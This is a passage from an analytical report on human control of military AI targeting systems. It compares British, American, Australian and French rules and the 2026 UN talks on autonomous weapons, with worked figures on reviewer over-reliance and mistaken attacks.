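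The ministry also requires humans to remain in the loop, and in its example of AI-supported decisions, operators validate the AI's output against the rules of engagement. This is consistent with the slogan if the automation applies to moving and sorting data and the exceptions include every decision to strike, but not if people handle only the cases that the machine refers to them. Read literally, the requirement has the humans in the loop "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Presumably the ministry meant that the AI should augment and the humans decide, but a contractor could reasonably ask which was intended, and the ministry should correct the sentence before anyone designs to it.

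The Challenge Book has some good features, including the ministry's request for an auditable record of how each decision was made and for data that users can trace to its source. An investigator could use such a record to find an out-of-date entry after an error, and a reviewer could in principle find it beforehand. The ministry also wants to rehearse new weapons and procedures in simulation on the targeting web itself. Testers could use the same facility to plant false targets and count how many the staff reject.

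Its treatment of trust is less satisfactory. Users "need to trust the outputs" through transparency and reliability, and commanders should authorise action "with confidence". Both are requirements for more trust, but the experiments support trust that falls when the system is wrong. The ministry also wants duty holders to understand the effect of software updates without "long and process driven assurance", partly through continuous automated reviews. Faster assurance would be welcome if it works, but an automated review of a new classifier is unlikely to reveal that operators have become worse at spotting its mistakes.

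The ministry recognises that skills fade, that users will have to keep up with a changing system, and that exercises should simulate disrupted networks. It also asks how technology can reduce the training burden, although by Bainbridge's argument users will need more training if the web works well.

#### Contractors and critics

The British Army's part of the web is Project Asgard, a prototype of which it tested in Estonia in 2025. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will compete for Asgard work under a four-year agreement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The agreement focuses on the "Decide" part of the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, so private firms will design much of what officers see when they judge a target.

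Drone Wars UK, which opposes the programme, argues that at 1,000 targets a day even a 1 per cent failure rate could mean ten incidents of civilian casualties daily. That rate would produce ten wrong targets a day, but the number of civilian casualty incidents could be lower or higher, because some wrong targets will be empty and strikes on correct targets also kill civilians. The calculation still shows why a failure rate that sounds small may be unacceptable.

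Analysts who favour the web also think that software is only part of the problem. In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, concludes that the web's success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. An earlier RUSI paper, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, calls for changes in who has authority to approve strikes, together with strong legal and ethical safeguards. Delegating this authority to more officers would give each reviewer more time, but it would also leave decisions to people with less experience and fewer lawyers nearby.

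### The five questions

| Question | Maven and the American rules | The Digital Targeting Web and the British rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns functions? | The Joint Staff foresees AI initiating actions, but the known passages do not specify which | JSP 936 requires an analysis of functions; the ministry already assumes automation |
| Can the operator intervene? | A person approves each strike; no known minimum time or limit on load | Humans stay in the loop; no minimum time or limit on load |
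| Is trust matched to reliability? | A warning against over-reliance; no published figures on errors that users catch | Transparency and traceable data; the stated aim is that users trust the output |
| What training? | No standard in the published passages of the doctrine | Realistic, repeated training; practice with wrong recommendations only advised |
| Are operator and machine tested together? | Exercises measure speed and staff numbers; no published joint accuracy | JSP 936 gives operators a part in testing; simulation on the web could extend it |

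The British column looks better partly because Britain has published more. American commanders may have secret limits and test results, and Britain's Digital Targeting Web has not yet been used in a war. But secrecy does not explain the gap both countries share on the second question. Both publicly promise that a human will decide and that decisions will be faster, but neither has stated the minimum time a person needs to decide.

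### The case that such software protects civilians

Manual targeting, the baseline against which AI decision support is compared, is itself prone to error. According to Army Times, Probasco describes the process without Maven as full of inefficiencies and chances for error, as staff collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand. Tired people copying coordinates between systems make mistakes that software would not. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

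Software can also find information that people have lost. According to the officials' account of Minab, the analyst's 2019 remarks were in the wrong system. A network connecting the two systems could have shown them to whoever reviewed the site. Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggested automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with anomalies referred to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, though nobody has published how many it has caught or missed.

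Looking for reasons not to strike is probably the best use of AI in targeting. It gives the reviewer evidence to consider, and a false alarm usually only causes a delay. The danger is that reviewers will treat the absence of a warning as clearance. Some Central Command staff reportedly assumed this about Maven before it had such a function.

Suppose reviewers alone catch 60 per cent of bad targets, and a checking program independently catches 70 per cent. Together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 88 per cent. If the reviewers relax because of the program and catch only 20 per cent, the total falls to 76 per cent, still more than the 60 per cent they catch alone. With a weaker program that catches 30 per cent, the relaxed reviewers and the program together catch only 44 per cent, which is worse than having no program. Buyers therefore need to know how good the program is and how it affects reviewers.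 They should also tell reviewers what it does not check.

Greater accuracy may not reduce total harm if the number of strikes grows faster than the error rate falls. A force that makes 100 strikes a day with a 5 per cent error rate hits five wrong targets a day. If software cuts the error rate to 1 per cent but raises the number of strikes to 1,000 a day, the force hits ten. Supporters of the software can answer that speed may only bring forward strikes that would have happened anyway. If a war requires 5,000 strikes, the better system hits 50 wrong targets instead of 250, and the war may end sooner. Which case applies depends on whether commanders stop when they run out of important targets or lower their standards because the list keeps refilling.

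## Australia, France and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

American and British rules call for human judgement or involvement in the use of a weapon, but the amount depends on the case. Australia has instead described to other governments the whole series of controls that any weapon passes through. France starts from the chain of command and considers what a commander may never delegate. All four countries then had to agree on wording with 124 others at the United Nations, where a single objection can block a text.

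### Australia's system of control

In 2019 Australia gave a UN expert group a paper on its "system of control", in which control over a weapon is spread across many stages rather than exercised at one decisive moment. Control begins with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, training and rules of engagement, and ends with a review after the weapon's use. Australia already handled ordinary weapons this way and argued that the same approach would work for autonomous ones. NATO's researchers later took a similar view of control over a system's whole life.

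Patriot is a good test of the idea because the US Army had some version of nearly every stage in 2003. Engineers had set the criteria for classifying targets, instructors had certified the crews, and commanders had issued rules of engagement. But errors at one stage went uncorrected at the others, because crews and trainers assumed that the software was right. The review stage had already failed after the 1991 Gulf War, when reported near misses did not lower the Army's confidence in the system.

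A series of controls therefore protects people only if a later stage can find earlier mistakes and send them back for correction. Australia's final stage could do this if someone also reviews attacks that seemed to go well.

### Five facets and three tools

The best-known Australian guidance on military AI, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), came out of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019 with 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted short propositions about what military AI ought or ought not to do, attached evidence, and voted on each other's. The organisers then sorted the results into twenty topics under five "facets", or broad areas of inquiry. Kate Devitt later proposed the "advance control directive" for commanders.

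| Facet | Main question | Some of its topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the AI? | Education, command |
| Governance | What keeps the AI under control? | Human factors, transparency, confidence |
| Trust | What justifies trusting the AI? | Safety, testing, supply chains, misuse |
| Law | How can forces use the AI lawfully? | Surrender, protected symbols, de-escalation |
| Traceability | What record does the AI leave? | Explainability, accountability |

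"Trust" is broader here than in Lee and See's work. It mostly concerns whether the defence organisation has good grounds to rely on a system, including whether a foreign supplier could cut it off. An operator's own trust belongs as much under governance as under "trust", and human factors is one of seven topics under governance.

Devitt and colleagues offered three tools rather than another set of principles, because participants had noticed that existing principles could conflict and achieved little without a method for applying them. Suppose a company is developing software that labels small boats on the radar screen of a patrol aircraft. In the first tool, a checklist, the company describes the military setting, the decisions the software supports, and how the software will work with its operators. In the second, a risk matrix, it lists each risk and a proposed treatment. One row might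 list the risk that operators accept wrong labels late in a long patrol, with a compulsory camera check as the treatment. The third tool is a formal Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan, which the contractor must write as part of the project's documents if the project is large and its ethical risk exceeds a threshold.

The third tool has the most force because a contractor who fails to deliver a required document has broken a contract, whereas a buyer cannot enforce a principle. But the threshold has a weakness similar to that of the British risk rating, because the company estimates the risk early, possibly before it has watched any tired operators use the software.

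The report is not official policy. It states that it represents neither the Department of Defence nor the Australian government, and that it should help develop later policy and doctrine. Its evidence is uneven because participants could cite anything from Wikipedia to peer-reviewed research, so it is best read as a well-organised list of questions.

### The French opinion of 2021

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. It divides these weapons into two classes, one of which is fully autonomous weapons. These can change their own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, and can act without a human command assessing the situation. The committee rejected them because they would break the chain of command and nobody could ensure that they complied with the law of war. It still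 wanted France to continue research on autonomy, partly so that the country could defend itself against others with fewer scruples.

A partly autonomous weapon may identify, classify and engage targets, but only as tasks that a commander has assigned to it. The committee accepted these weapons on several conditions, of which the following concern commanders and operators:

- The commander assesses the situation first and sets limits on targets, area and time.
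- The weapon cannot alter its rules of engagement, and a new mission needs human approval.
- The commander continues to follow the situation and report on it.
- The weapon has a means of emergency deactivation.
- Commanders and operators receive training in its use and its limits.

France defines "fully autonomous" weapons almost as narrowly as Britain did in 2017. The radar-hunting Harpy is autonomous under the US directive, but France would class it as only partly autonomous if a commander had set its area and its list of radars. France's refusal of fully autonomous weapons therefore rules out few existing weapons, if any, and most of the restriction comes from its conditions on partly autonomous ones.

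Suppose a French commander sends ten drones to attack artillery inside a five-kilometre square for half an hour, and the enemy jams their data link. On a natural reading of the opinion, the drones may continue to attack guns in the square until the time runs out, but they may not pursue a gun that has left it or switch to a headquarters they find. This is clearer than the British minister's phrase about taking people out of the loop "when required", because the commander has to decide everything in advance and the drones cannot add to those decisions.

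From a human factors point of view, the most useful condition is that the commander must keep assessing the situation. On 2 April 2003 the Patriot tactical director gave a lawful order without considering what the computer would do with it. Most rules about interfaces concern the person at the console, but the French conditions place the duty to understand on the person giving such orders. The committee did not specify how recent an assessment must be, though a commander's knowledge that a valley is empty may be out of date two hours later.

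### The five questions

| Question | Australia: system of control and method | France: ethics committee's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns functions? | Project teams, who explain how the AI works with its operators | Commanders, within limits they set for each mission |
| Can the operator intervene? | Controls at many stages; no minimum time | Emergency deactivation and approval of new missions; no minimum time |
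| Is trust matched to reliability? | Testing and confidence are topics for each project | Commanders must know the weapon's limits; no set measure |
| What training? | Training is one of the stages of control | Training for commanders as well as operators |
| Are operator and machine tested together? | Left to the project's test plan | Not a separate condition |

The French committee made a real improvement by including commanders in the fourth row. Hawley's criticisms of Patriot training mainly concerned crews, but the director who ordered launchers to ready and the captain of the *Gettysburg* both held command positions.

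An ethics committee can only advise the minister. In Britain, JSP 936 makes these ideas compulsory for weapons projects. Searches up to early December 2026 found no public Australian or French rule that does the same, though internal orders may exist. The most recent evidence of either country's policy comes from its diplomats.

### A convention that works by consensus

The diplomats met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. All 128 member states must agree to any decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something else.

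The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the group had adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But delegates had agreed to "stop the clock" that evening and finished in the early hours of Saturday.

#### Which weapons the text covers

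The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as an integrated set of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Shortly before the final version was adopted, the chair read out a statement that delegates should understand it to cover systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. The United Nations transcript shows that the group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

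The UN description closes the gap that the word "intended" leaves in the American directive. When a force uses a drone that can carry out a whole attack alone, the description covers that drone even if its maker says that an operator always approves the attack.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets" much as the American directive does, using the same example of a particular formation. The drone swarm sent to find missile batteries is therefore autonomous under the chair's explanation as well as the directive's.

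#### Human judgement and control

The elements state that compliance with the law of war requires human judgement and control, and specify how people exercise both. They also restrict weapons that cannot comply with that law, call for measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and address responsibility and accountability.

The phrase "control and human judgment", used by both the chair and Türkiye's delegate, is loose. Because "human" comes after "control", a narrow reading requires only the judgement to be human, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes both to be human. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. According to a commentary for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, the report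 does little more than restate existing law.

Another change affects operators directly. On 3 September the chair explained that he had amended a paragraph because an understanding of a weapon is "difficult to ensure". The text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair had a point, since no government can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon. But an engineer with a week in a laboratory can understand many things that a sergeant cannot grasp in a minute. Governments could have promised to test whether trained operators understand the weapon, which is easier than guaranteeing that they will.

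### What changed on the last day

On 3 September the four allies had been fairly content with the draft. Australia was "broadly supportive" and considered the human role a key part of it. France could "live with" the text and reminded colleagues that it was not a treaty. Britain wanted it to be legally and operationally sound. The American delegate thought it was a good basis for further work but wanted to be certain that it did not present good practice as law.

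American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post report. The cuts included:

- the requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable;
- references to explainability and traceability;
- references to the design and development of weapons, and to ethics;
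- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

The American concern about law is worth taking seriously because the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on targeting, while Britain, France and Australia have. Wording that restates an obligation Australia already has might therefore create a new one for the United States. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not accept terms like "reliable" as settled legal language.

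However, a non-binding text could have called for reliability as good practice without describing it as law. The United States was declining to endorse internationally much of what the Pentagon's own directive already requires, including realistic tests and technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

Removing design and development from the text matters for the operator, because designers decide how many targets appear on the screen, what evidence comes with them and how long the operator has to veto an attack. Those decisions come first in Australia's system of control. The text retains some measures for a weapon's life cycle, but a rule that applies only once a weapon exists takes effect when most of its interface is already expensive to change.

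The lost requirement for human review would have covered AI that recommends targets, which rules on autonomous weapons mostly leave out because people often still launch the weapons. How much protection it would have given is less clear, since a headquarters could look at each target for ten seconds and claim to have reviewed them all.

### The Red Cross's objection

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was dissatisfied with the July draft even before these cuts. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but proposed two additions.

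One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful killings. Attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers is forbidden, but they still have the features that a sensor might use to identify them as soldiers. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

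The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Objects such as buses and bridges become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carried troops for a time and then went back to carrying civilians. Earlier versions of the text contained this restriction.

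The second proposal fits the human factors evidence well, because it limits the machine to targets that a sensor has some chance of identifying. A tank looks like a tank whatever its crew is doing, but judging whether a bus is a military objective requires knowledge of its recent history and its passengers. The rule would not prevent every serious mistake, because it reduces the number of things a machine may attack without making its classifications more accurate. Incoming missiles and fighter aircraft are both military objectives by nature, but Patriot has still misidentified one as the other.

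The restriction would also put armed forces at a disadvantage. An enemy could move ammunition in civilian lorries, which an autonomous weapon would not be allowed to attack. A person could still do so after checking, so in practice only people could attack ambiguous targets.

### Two more years

The member states met again from 16 to 20 November 2026 and gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, Yeni Şafak reports. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

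| Country | September text | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sought flexibility on human judgement; helped to remove several safeguards | Five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument |
| Britain | Welcomed the report and wanted a mandate that built on it | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| France | Accepted the draft of 3 September as it stood | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
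| Australia | Broadly supported the draft of 3 September | Among neither the named opponents of a treaty nor its leading advocates |

RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* summarises a Guardian report on the positions of Britain and France in November. Germany joined them, while Belgium, also a NATO member, belonged to a group that wanted a treaty within a year. The diplomats quoted in the summary blamed Russia for drawing out the talks and said the American delegation had looked for a compromise. More than 100 states wanted new law.

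Washington set out its reasons in a paper of 4 November, which Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* describes. The United States argued that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the states that ratified it, and that autonomous functions can improve compliance with the law and reduce the danger to civilians.

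The argument about speed is reasonable, because this convention has not banned or restricted a new kind of weapon since the mid-1990s, but it fits badly with a request for five more years. Additional Protocol I already places close allies under separate legal regimes. The last argument may well be true of some weapons, but a government can show this for a particular weapon only with evidence of how reliably it identifies its targets. A call for reliability was among the passages the United States helped to remove.

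The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to immediately begin negotiating binding rules. According to Anews, it pointed to a resolution that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters of a treaty could take the matter there. The resulting treaty would probably have stronger wording but lack the signatures of the countries that build most of the weapons.

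### Workload, time and trust

The chair's summary of the adopted elements does not cover how many decisions one operator may have to make, how long each takes, or whether operators' trust matches a weapon's reliability. Removing the words "predictable" and "reliable" made the question of trust harder to address, because trust cannot be matched to a reliability that nobody has measured.

Older agreed wording is more helpful. In 2023 the same expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should give operators adequate training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such limits can make up for some of what an overloaded operator cannot do. If *n* civilian vehicles are in the search area at the start, *r* more arrive every hour, the search lasts *T* hours, and the weapon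 mistakes a fraction *f* of them for targets, then

expected mistaken attacks = *f*(*n* + *rT*)

The figures below are invented. There are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Sixty vehicles an hour enter the larger square, and thirty an hour enter the smaller one, whose sides are half as long.

| Limits on a drone swarm | Civilian vehicles met | Mistaken for targets | Expected mistaken attacks |
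|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² for two hours, any military vehicle | 220 | 1 in 500 | 0.44 |
| 5 km² for half an hour, any military vehicle | 40 | 1 in 500 | 0.08 |
| 5 km² for half an hour, tanks only | 40 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.008 |

The tighter limits on area and time cut the expected errors by about four-fifths, and restricting the swarm to tanks cuts the remaining errors by nine-tenths. These reductions don't depend on an operator noticing anything during the attack, but a commander must choose the limits beforehand, with enough time and information to choose them well. The 2023 wording omits this requirement.

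The experts could fill this gap in 2027 and 2028 by asking each state to test whether trained operators and commanders can make an informed choice in the time a weapon allows. They would not need to specify a number of seconds, which no single text could sensibly do for both a naval gun and a drone swarm. States would keep the results secret, as they usually do with legal reviews of new weapons, but a government that had accepted such a duty would still have to run timed tests with people before using the system.
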